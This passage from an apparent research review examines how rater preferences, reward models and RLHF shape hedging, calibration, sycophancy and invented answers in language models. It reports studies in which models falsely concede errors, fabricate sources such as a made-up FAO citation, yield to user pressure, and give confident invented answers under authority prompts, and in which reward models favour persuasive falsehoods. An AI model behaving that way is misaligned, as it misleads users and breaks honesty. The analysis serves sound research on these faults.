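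Random inconsistency cannot, however, create a consistent preference for answers. That requires a cue that pushes many raters the same way, such as whether a response gives a year. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably judge clear differences in quality consistently. Wording should therefore influence raters most when neither response is obviously better, which is common when they can't check the facts.

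### Verdicts on the predictions

The first seven predictions in the table come from the conversational account and the last from the view that raters' penalties are justified.

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Strengtheners gain nothing over plain statements | Supported, by one count of mixed datasets |
| Hedged answers lose to plain statements | Supported, but the gap is small and differences in accuracy could explain it |
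| Hedged answers beat non-answers | Untested |
| A reason softens the penalty for not answering | Supported for safety refusals, and for admissions of ignorance when these are rare |
| Pointing the user elsewhere helps more than a reason | Not supported for safety refusals; untested for "I don't know" |
| Questions back lose even when they are needed | Unresolved, since the clearest case looks like a scoring convention |
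| Penalties vary with language and setting | Reliance on hedged answers varies with language; ratings are untested |
| The penalty disappears when the competing answer is wrong | Contradicted by satisfaction ratings, though participants couldn't be sure which answers were wrong |

A general taste for confident wording is the least supported explanation, because strengtheners did not help. People appear to mark down non-answers, including some that are more honest than the alternative. The best sign that conversational expectations contribute is that giving a reason helps, but a rater who wants information and can't reliably spot errors would make many of the same choices. The evidence that human raters penalize hedges is still mainly a difference of about half a percentage point between rejected and chosen texts.

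## Does a small penalty in the ratings become a large one in the model?

Raters in public datasets show only a slight dislike of hedges, yet trained models often give wrong answers without hedging. Sadi and colleagues found no hedge in 75% of the wrong answers they collected from five open models. If raters' preference is responsible for much of this, training must magnify it. That could happen when the reward model learns from the ratings, or later, when the language model learns from the reward model.

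### How a split vote becomes a fixed ranking

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links comparisons to scores. It assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. For responses A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B),

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. When their rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time, and when they differ by 3, it wins 95% of the time.

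Training infers rewards from raters' choices. Suppose raters often see "It opened in 1911" beside "I think it opened in 1911" and pick the one without "I think" 55% of the time. The difference in reward that fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.20.

That number fairly reflects how divided the raters were. But the reward model gives the plain reply the higher score every time, even though the raters preferred the hedged reply 45% of the time.

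Some systems generate several replies and keep the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. If half of a model's replies contain a hedge that slightly lowers their reward, and the replies don't otherwise differ, a hedged reply is kept only when all N are hedged. That happens about 6% of the time with four replies and 0.4% with eight. A reward gap a thousand times smaller would give the same result, because only the ranking of the replies matters.

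### What reinforcement learning does with the gap

In reinforcement learning, the size of the gap does matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed an idealised version of this step in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They studied agreement with users' mistakes, but their basic result holds for any feature of a response, including a hedge.

They start from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to raise the average reward without moving too far from the starting model:

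average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number β sets how hard the training pushes. When β is large, distance costs little and the model can chase reward more freely. The best possible solution gives each response the probability

starting probability × e^(β × reward) / Z,

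where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With only two possible replies, Z cancels out. Training multiplies the odds of the plain reply by e^(β × gap), and a gap of 0.20 in the exponent adds up quickly. If the starting model hedges half the time, the formula gives these results:

| β | Share of replies with a hedge |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 5 | 27% |
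| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 2% |

At β = 1, the model hedges exactly as often as raters chose the hedged reply. Higher values exaggerate the raters' preference. The result also depends on how often the model hedged initially. A model that started at only 20% would hedge about 3% of the time at β = 10.

These figures are illustrative. The two replies differ only in the hedge, and the values of β are not estimates for any real chatbot. But the example shows that a 55–45 split among raters is enough, in principle, to produce a model that almost never hedges.

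### When hedging rises and when it falls

Real responses differ in many ways at once, so a hedge may come with other things that raters like or dislike. Shapira and colleagues give a general condition that covers this. Let g be 1 for a response with a hedge and 0 for one without. The change in the rate of hedging is then

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's own responses. In words, hedging becomes more common if hedged responses tend to have larger values of e^(βr) than the others, and less common if they tend to have smaller ones.

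When β is small, it is enough to compare average rewards. Hedging falls if

E[r | hedge] < E[r | no hedge],

meaning that the starting model's hedged responses earn less on average than its unhedged ones. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this gap in averages can be calculated from the choices themselves. For every pairing of a hedged with an unhedged response, one takes the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the unhedged one, then averages the results.

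Stronger training can turn a rise in hedging into a fall. Suppose half of a model's replies are hedged, 40% are plain with no visible fault, and 10% are plain with an obvious blunder. Against a hedged reply, the plain replies with no visible fault win 55% of the time and those with a blunder win 2%. Raters therefore prefer the hedged reply to a plain one about 56% of the time, and hedged replies have a higher average reward. Training at β = 1 raises the share of hedged replies slightly, to 50.5%, but training at β = 10 lowers it to 14%.

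This happens because strong training favours the highest-scoring kind of reply, regardless of how its group scores on average. Here, the highest-scoring kind is an unhedged reply with no fault that raters can see. Raters usually can't tell when a reply gives the wrong opening year for a small-town library, so training would not remove that error. The model could therefore end up seldom hedging even if raters prefer hedged replies overall.

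The size of the change also depends on how varied the starting model's replies are. If the model already hedges nearly always or almost never, modest training has little effect on how often it hedges.

Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to test whether sycophancy changes in the predicted direction. On a substantial minority of prompts, a reward model scored agreement higher than correction on average, and choosing from more replies made agreement more common. Agreement became rarer with more replies on prompts where the reward model scored correction higher.

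The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. In practice, reward models learn from limited data and can score unfamiliar responses wrongly, while reinforcement learning stops before the optimum or arrives at odd ways to earn reward. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that such complications could change the predicted effects. The formula shows that amplification is possible, but finding out whether training amplifies a penalty on hedges requires measurement.

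### Scores for the start of an answer

Zhou and colleagues tested one reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on the four public datasets in which hedges were slightly more common among rejected texts. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with replies in 30 common wordings. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with strengtheners 0.82 and replies with hedges −1.86.

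Under the Bradley-Terry model, these scores imply that raters would choose plain wording over a hedge more than 99% of the time. The margin in the datasets was only about 9%, so the reward model appears to have greatly amplified a slight preference.

But Zhou and colleagues describe the scored reply as just a marker such as "I think it's", so the replies seem to have left out the answer, a city. A reward model trained on complete responses has little basis for scoring such a fragment, and the scores may partly reflect how odd each fragment was.

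The reward model also scored strengthened wording more than three points lower than plain wording, though people in the same study relied on the two about equally. So the model was not simply rewarding whatever sounds confident to people. Part of the penalty for hedges may have been a penalty for any preamble before the answer.

### Reward models and complete answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *One Bias After Another*. They gave reward models complete answers to questions from four benchmarks covering school mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and academic subjects. Each answer had a direct version, "The answer is...", and a hedged one, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...".

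They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the direct right answer first, followed by the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the direct wrong answer. A hedge should lower the score slightly when the answer is right and raise it when the answer is wrong.

The five reward models mostly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a prominent ranking of reward models at the time, preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer on only 0.7% of the mathematics questions and 2.4% of the academic ones. The one exception was on one of the four benchmarks, where a model from the Allen Institute for AI preferred the hedged version 63% of the time. That model favoured direct wrong answers on the other three.

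When two replies give the same answer, even a tiny penalty for hedging decides the comparison every time, so a near-unanimous result like Skywork-Llama-8B's doesn't mean that the penalty is large. A more telling test is whether the penalty makes a hedged right answer lose to an unhedged wrong one.

The penalty was often large in the reward models. Adding a hedge to the right answer while leaving the wrong one direct reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged right answer above the direct wrong answer only 26.5% of the time.

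This test also helps to interpret Zhou and colleagues' scores, because one of the five models was the OpenAssistant model they had used. With complete answers, it scored the direct version of a wrong answer higher in 61–73% of cases, depending on the benchmark. This is a clear bias, but the figure should have been close to 100% if the gap of nearly six points between plain and hedged fragments had carried over to complete answers. The newer models showed much larger penalties.

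Fein and colleagues didn't include a version that expressed certainty, such as "I'm certain the answer is...", in this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the penalty was for uncertainty and how much was for the extra words before the answer.

### Removing one direction

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the penalty from inside the reward models. A reward model converts a response into sets of numbers, called activations, and calculates the reward from the last set. They averaged these activations over many hedged answers, did the same for the direct versions, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that roughly represents hedging.

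If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the list of activations for a new response, the correction is

corrected h = h − (p · h) p.

This deletes the part of the activations along the hedging direction and leaves the rest unchanged. The reward model then calculates its score as usual, without any retraining.

The correction removed nearly all of the loss in accuracy:

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (percentage points) | After the correction |
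|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

A negative number means that the hedged right answers did slightly better than the direct ones.

After the correction, the models' treatment of hedges also depended more on whether they could identify the right answer. Before it, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of a right answer almost regardless of whether it could pick out that answer. Afterwards, it preferred the direct version in 59–74% of cases where it could and in 23–51% of cases where it couldn't.

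The success of such a simple correction suggests that these models had learned a general rule against hedges. Deleting one direction left average accuracy on a broad test of reward models unchanged at 70.1%. The deletion should have made the models' judgements worse if they had been weighing whether each hedge was warranted.

But the method can remove useful information. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to right answers and checked whether a reward model's preferred label tracked the model's own accuracy. A full correction roughly doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B, from 0.18 to 0.39, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half of the component left the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged.

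They did not train a language model with the corrected rewards, so it is still unknown whether such a model would hedge more often, and in the right places.

### Stated confidence and two ways to correct it

The best evidence that a bias in rewards reaches the trained model comes from confidence expressed in numbers rather than words. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering commonsense questions. Preference-trained models gave mostly high ratings, while the versions from before preference training used more of the scale.

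To find out why, the researchers took responses from an existing test of reward models and added confidence ratings at random. When the same response appeared with a high rating and with a low one, the reward models consistently preferred the version with the high rating, whether people had judged the response good or bad. When the good response had a low rating and the bad one a high rating, the reward models chose the bad response much more often than before.

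Raters probably did not teach the models this directly. Leng and colleagues point out that the usual comparison data rarely include requests for a confidence rating, or responses that give one. The reward models had probably learned something from ordinary text, such as a link between confident wording and good answers, and applied it to a format that raters had seldom judged.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. Both keep Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF typically uses.

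The first remedy, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on versions of the same response that state different levels of confidence. The model learns to score the high-confidence version above the low-confidence one if raters chose the response, and below it if they rejected the response. The researchers still add the confidence ratings as random numbers, so the method needs no new human judgements.

PPO-C leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts the reward during training. It first removes the confidence rating and scores the bare answer, then compares that score with a running average of recent scores:

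new reward = bare reward + 2 × (bare reward − running average) × (confidence − 0.5),

with confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1 and an answer scores 2. With a stated confidence of 0.9, its new reward is 2.8, but with a stated confidence of 0.1 it is only 1.2. For an answer that scores 0, the effect is reversed. High confidence lowers the reward to −0.8, while low confidence raises it to 0.8.

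The researchers tested the remedies on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. When Llama3-8B answered the commonsense questions directly, the error was 17.3 percentage points after ordinary PPO, 12.1 after PPO-M and 4.6 after PPO-C. Accuracy stayed at 76–77%.

Leng and colleagues also ran PPO with the original reward model, using the same requests for confidence ratings as in PPO-M. The calibration error on the commonsense questions was 22.2 points, compared with 12.1 with the retrained reward model. The prompts and the algorithm were the same, so the difference came from the reward model.

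They say in their summary that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than before preference training, but their results are less clear. On Llama3-8B, the calibration error fell in nine of 12 comparisons. On Mistral-7B, it rose more often than it fell, though only slightly.

Rising accuracy explains some of the improvement. When Llama3-8B reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, PPO raised its accuracy from 55% to 74%, and its calibration error fell from 44 to 26 points. Accuracy and calibration error add up to almost 100 both before and after PPO, so the model's confidence must have been close to 100% throughout. Its calibration improved because it made fewer mistakes while its confidence stayed about the same. The model was therefore already extremely overconfident on these problems before preference training began.

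Both remedies match stated confidence to whether a response earns a high reward or was chosen by raters, without using an answer key. If raters or the reward model rate a wrong answer highly, the training will reward the language model for expressing confidence in it.

### Models before and after preference training

Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training, using prompts that mostly asked for some sign of certainty. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained by imitation produced more hedges than strengtheners, while the version with RLHF did the opposite. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way.

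The reversal doesn't require raters to have favoured strengtheners, and in the public datasets they didn't. When a prompt asks for either a hedge or a strengthener, a penalty for hedges leaves strengtheners as the obvious alternative.

The comparison can't separate the effects of imitation training from those of preference training, because the Llama 2 chat models had been through both. The OpenAI models were commercial products and may have differed in other ways. The reversal was also far from complete. Across the nine chat and instruction models that Zhou and colleagues tested, 20% of replies contained strengtheners and 14% hedges, and two of the smaller models still hedged more than they strengthened.

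Sadi and colleagues' 2026 results are also much less extreme than the 2% in the worked example. Their five models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than the rest (64% compared with 40%), but hedging was a poor guide to errors because most wrong answers had no hedge.

Other research looks at the probabilities that models assign to their answers. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 became a standard reference for the loss of calibration after training, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* still cites it for that finding. According to the review in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, a 2023 study found that the confidence such models state in words or numbers is better calibrated than their probabilities. A 2024 study found that stated confidence is still often too high, possibly because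 models imitate how people talk about uncertainty.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that five base models and their finished versions gave to answers on 22,267 trivia questions. It counted wrong answers to which a model gave an average probability of at least 95% per token (a word or part of one). The base models each made between 38 and 104 such errors, while the finished versions each made between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

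The chat format accounted for part of the increase. When Huang and colleagues gave three finished models the same bare prompts as the base models, the finished models made fewer confident errors than they had in the chat format, but still 4 to 14 times as many as the base models. In one family of models that they followed through its training stages, imitation training reduced the models' uncertainty about how to begin an answer, and preference training then widened the gap between the favoured option and the others.

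These probabilities show that preference training isn't the only stage that makes models more confident in their mistakes, though they don't measure how confident the models sounded.

The effect of later training on confidence also depends on the method. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Imitation did the most to keep confidence informative while the model was still reasoning, which helps in deciding when to stop early. Reinforcement learning gave the most useful confidence signal once the reasoning was complete. With a third training method, filtering out low-confidence answers made the results worse.

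### Raters, reward models or the training method?

Some of the sharpening comes from the training method rather than from what raters like. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three ways of training the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on identical data: imitation, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation. The data came from seven benchmark tasks and included exercises in which the model judged its own answers. Imitation left the model well calibrated, with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, while the other two methods made its confidence more extreme. Because the model had already been through reinforcement learning, the result also suggests that later imitation training can repair some of the damage.

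Huang and colleagues found a similar effect when they kept the preferences the same and changed only the training objective. Direct preference optimisation rewards the model for widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses, and they prove that this incentive never disappears, however wide the gap becomes. They trained Mistral-7B for ten passes over the same preference pairs. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. When they limited the gap, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and kept its accuracy.

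After a single pass, though, the limit had reduced confident errors by only 2.4%. Endless widening is therefore a risk of training for a long time on the same pairs, and may explain little about models whose developers stop early. Qwen3-8B, another model that Huang and colleagues tested, showed no runaway widening.

Most pairs have only one rater, which may add to this problem. If 100 raters judged the same pair and split 55 to 45, the best-fitting gap would be 0.20. With one rater, the data record only a win for one response, and a larger gap always fits that single result better. Other pairs, in which the hedged response won, should limit the general penalty for hedges. But a model trained many times on the same pairs can memorise which response won each one, and then nothing limits the gap.

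Reinforcement learning does not inherently discourage hedging, however. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) shows the reverse problem in image-captioning models, and it penalizes captions that hedge systematically to get a better score from the automatic judge. Each hedge beyond an allowance for the caption's length multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it to about 61% of its original value. The designers wrote this penalty themselves instead of learning it from raters, so models trained this way may hedge less because of a rule that no rater applied.

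From these results, I think raters account for a fairly small part of the effect's size, though possibly more of its direction. Their choices slightly disfavor hedges, and reinforcement learning needs some such bias in the reward to reduce hedging. But the reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests penalized hedges much more than raters did. They did so in right and wrong answers alike, often strongly enough to make a right answer lose. Some of them may have learned the penalty partly from comparisons made by other models.

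The ratings may lean against hedged answers only because those answers are wrong more often. A reward model can learn this association and then penalise hedging even when the answer is correct. In that case, the raters were judging accuracy, and the reward model introduced the bias against hedging when it generalised from their choices.

To settle how much of the penalty for hedging comes from the ratings and how much from training, researchers would collect comparisons between answers that differ only in a hedge, train a reward model on them, and then train a language model against it. They would measure the penalty at each stage, then repeat the experiment with the raters' preference for plain answers balanced out. Leng and colleagues came closest, in a study of stated confidence, but their reward models' bias seems not to have come from ratings of confidence.

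The effect on non-answers is even less certain, because none of these reward-model tests compared an answer with a bare "I don't know". The formula does suggest how a model might almost stop abstaining. If raters chose an answer over "I don't know" 80% of the time, and the starting model abstained on a fifth of questions, the trained model would abstain on about one in 4,000 at β = 5. However, scoring answers only as right or wrong could produce the same result.

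## Do the same preferences explain sycophancy and invented answers?

If raters apply conversational norms, their preference for answers should encourage models to invent them, and their separate preference for agreement should encourage sycophancy. Both faults leave users with wrong information, but we may learn little about one from evidence about the other.

### Where the two preferences coincide and conflict

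Suppose a user asks, "Why did the library close in 1921?" about a town library that has never closed. The reply "Because of a fire" accepts the user's premise and answers the question, while "It didn't close in 1921" contradicts the user and gives no reason for a closure. A preference for agreeing with users and a preference for giving answers both favour the invented fire, so a model that fails on questions like this could have learned either one.

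Other questions separate the preference for agreement from the preference for an answer. A model that corrects a user's wrong date disagrees but still answers. "What year did the library open?" contains no opinion to agree with, so a made-up year can't be sycophantic. The preferences can also conflict. If the user says "Nobody knows when the library opened, do they?", agreeing means giving no date, so a model that invents one contradicts the user.

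Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, give an example of both sycophancy and an invented answer. GPT-4 correctly said that China was the largest producer of rice in 2020. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 apologised and said that, according to data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, it was India. The user had never mentioned India. GPT-4 could have agreed just by withdrawing its answer, but it also supplied a new one and a source. The user had asked for a best guess, which may have encouraged this.

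### What raters chose in Anthropic's data

Their founding study of sycophancy in working chatbots tested two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. When users questioned an answer as in the rice example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4 changed its first answer least often of the five, but still did so 32% of the time. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the models repeated the error in their analysis, although they could name the right poet when asked. So ignorance doesn't explain this kind of error, though it often explains fabrication.

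To find out whether raters had encouraged it, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted the Bradley-Terry model, splitting the difference in reward into 23 parts:

r(A) − r(B) = α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃.

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much raters cared about that feature when the other features were equal.

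The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, which conflicts with matching the user's views only when the user is wrong.

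The feature is broader than sycophancy, however. GPT-4 was told to judge which response agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". A vegetarian recipe for a user who says they don't eat meat would count as a match, and raters would be right to prefer it. Some of the six points must come from raters preferring responses that did what users wanted.

In some versions of the analysis, an "authoritative" style predicted raters' choices better than agreement did. GPT-4's instructions defined authoritative responses as confident, commanding or forceful, possibly at the expense of nuance. "It opened in 1911" fits that description better than a hedged answer does, without any claim to be certain. Raters may therefore like an assured manner, even though Zhou and colleagues found that strengtheners such as "I'm certain" brought no advantage. That finding is therefore weaker evidence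 against a general taste for confidence than it seemed.

### Convincing falsehoods and bare denials

Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where the user was definitely wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared responses that agreed with the user to responses that didn't. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response higher 95% of the time when the alternative was a short denial.

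That figure comes from comparing bare denials, such as "I don't think that's right" and "That seems wrong to me," with persuasive paragraphs, each the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. A bare denial tells the user almost nothing and lacks the reasons people usually give when they disagree. When the truthful response explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher. The model came close to an even split only on the hardest misconceptions, where it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time.

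Human raters also tended to choose the truthful explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and because they were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, they had no personal reason to want agreement. When they chose the false response, it was probably because they didn't notice it was false. Sycophantic answers can therefore win comparisons even if raters have no preference for agreement.

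Choosing the best of up to 32 responses with Claude 2's reward model made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a wrong attribution. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model more often repeated wrong attributions and slanted its feedback towards what the user wanted to hear. Sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

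In a further experiment, the researchers told a model to argue for the hardest misconceptions, then selected the best of 4,096 responses. About 75% of the responses chosen by Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those chosen by a perfect judge of truth. Truthful responses were often available, but the reward model scored other responses higher.

### How often reward models favour agreement

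Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, either as a tentative suggestion or as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average rewards. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often after a challenge.

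On the other 60–70%, these reward models scored correction higher, so they hadn't learned to favour agreement in every case. By contrast, most of the reward models Fein and colleagues tested penalised hedges in both right and wrong answers. Training on such rewards should make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others, which may be why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects. Overall, though, a model agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

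Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may find a supportive response kinder to the user, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may share the user's mistaken belief and choose the response that matches it. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person holds the belief in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on prompt writers' own judgements produces more sycophantic models than training on the judgements of independent raters.

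They don't test the conjecture, and existing results don't settle it. Anthropic's early raters held the conversations they judged, so the analysis of its helpfulness data mostly covers people judging replies to their own messages. The raters in the misconception experiment judged replies to other people. But the two studies also used different responses, and nobody has given the same pairs to both kinds of rater. If outside raters favored agreement as much as the people who wrote the prompts did, a wish to hear one's own views confirmed could not be the main cause of that preference.

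### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial chatbot began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update four days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback".

A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Before release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process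 and released the update.

People who press thumbs-up are judging replies to their own messages, as in Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, so the case is consistent with it. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory and fresher data. The company hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of this feedback.

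The case also fits the preference for agreement only loosely. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Little of this involves agreeing with a false statement. OpenAI doesn't specify whether paid raters supplied much of the main reward signal, but if they did, they may have been restraining sycophancy while ordinary users rewarded it.

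### Apologising without giving way

A simple explanation of sycophancy is that preference training teaches models to defer. If so, a model should apologise and change its answer when a user objects. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) examined these two reactions separately in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, using ideas from conversation analysis.

They asked 14 models 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history, then challenged each answer. The challenges ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false", and some questioned the model's competence or its right to give advice. This produced 32,340 replies. Another language model labelled what each reply did to the original claim and, separately, how it treated the user.

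Of the replies, 85% validated the user by apologising, praising the objection or expressing agreement, and only 2.3% openly resisted. Yet 65% kept the original claim unchanged, while 18% softened it, 15% dropped it and 1.5% replaced it with another. At least half of all replies therefore validated the user without changing the claim.

Apologies were a poor guide to whether the model had changed its answer. About a third of replies contained an apology, and 58.7% of those kept the claim, compared with 68.1% of replies without one. The model apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones.

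This is hard to reconcile with simple deference, but it looks much like the way people disagree. They often begin with partial agreement or an apology and then give their reasons, as in "I'm sorry for the confusion, but the capital is London." A model could have learned how people soften a disagreement without learning to give in, and it could have learned this from ordinary text as easily as from raters.

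A user who reads "You're absolutely right, I apologise" may wrongly think the model has corrected itself when it has only repeated its claim. But a reply that keeps a correct claim isn't sycophantic in substance, however apologetic it sounds. About 96% of the first answers to the purely factual questions were right, so keeping them was nearly always the better choice.

Some models did defer to the user. DeepSeek's 7B model, from 2024, dropped its claim in 40% of replies, while GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8%. Larger models weren't consistently firmer, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer commercial model, yielded much more often than average. Models also responded to challenges by referring the user to an outside authority, which neither agrees with the user nor insists on the original answer. They did this in 57% of replies on health advice, where the authority was typically a doctor, and in about 6% of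 replies on factual questions.

The challenges were simulated, and each conversation contained only one, so the results don't show how models behave when a user keeps pressing. The judge that labelled the conversations agreed with a human expert on exactly what happened to the claim only 71% of the time, though it was more reliable at telling whether the claim survived.

### Filling in what a question leaves out

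Fabrication has to be tested separately, with questions that contain no user opinion to agree with. Sadi and colleagues came closer to this by giving incomplete questions to five open models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Nvidia. Each model asked for the missing detail, such as which chief a question was about, or declined to answer on about a third of prompts (31.7% to 35.9%).

The rest of the time they answered, usually with no sign that anything was missing. Wrong answers to incomplete questions contained a hedge 27.3% of the time, and wrong answers to complete questions 22.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the unhedged answers were plain statements or contained a mild qualification such as "likely", which the researchers didn't count as a hedge. Only 2.1% of all wrong answers used emphatic wording such as "definitely".

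The models stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions. Neither of the leading explanations, raters' preference for answers and right-or-wrong scoring, accounts for this. "If you mean Geronimo, he was Apache" satisfies raters who want an answer, and a grader with an answer key would normally accept it. The models may have omitted such conditions because they were instructed to answer concisely, or because they copied ordinary writing, in which people seldom state what writer and reader both already know.

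Many of these answers are also not strictly fabrications. A reply that names the Lakota is wrong about Geronimo, but the Lakota were Sitting Bull's people. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns more generally that a mismatch with the answer key doesn't establish that the model hallucinated, or why. Sadi and colleagues likewise limit their claims to how the models behaved.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model gpt-oss-120b on questions with no right answer. They gave each model a person's ranking of single items, then asked about bundles of items. If neither bundle is better item for item, the ranking doesn't settle which one the person would want. All four models almost always picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when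 it contained one item and the other contained 20. They seldom said that this was an assumption.

The results for GPT-5.2 suggest that a model can have one of these faults without the other. It almost never dropped a claim when Alnasser and colleagues challenged it, yet it filled gaps in these questions without saying so. The tests are very different, so the contrast is only suggestive. In another task, GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b sometimes missed an answer instead of inventing one. They declared two items incomparable when a chain of stated comparisons showed how they compared.

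To be sure an answer is invented, researchers need a question the model cannot answer. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, De and Pavuluri (2026) asked seven models to infer people's pain ratings from transcripts that contained no information about pain. With cooperative prompts, six of the seven abstained on nearly all transcripts. When the prompts invoked authority, the same model could abstain from 18% to 100% of the time, depending on the phrasing. When forced to answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave confident invented ratings 53% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 76% of the time, while no other model exceeded 15%.

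Most of these models could clearly still abstain, but social pressure could make them invent answers where they would otherwise have abstained. A preference for answers alone doesn't explain this. The models may have been complying with an authority, as a sycophantic model complies with a user's opinion. A single prompt can therefore bring out both sycophancy and invented answers, although the two are defined differently.

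Models abstain much less often in some other tests. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice medical questions and offered "insufficient information" as an option. GPT-4o, by then an old model, did best, choosing that option only 38% of the time. The paper attributes the low rate to training on tasks that nearly always have an answer. That explanation is plausible and doesn't depend on raters' preferences, but the experiment couldn't test it because it only measured models that were already trained.

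### Abstention in the newest models

Current commercial models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and does not penalize declining to answer. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, although the company had since removed questions that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026).

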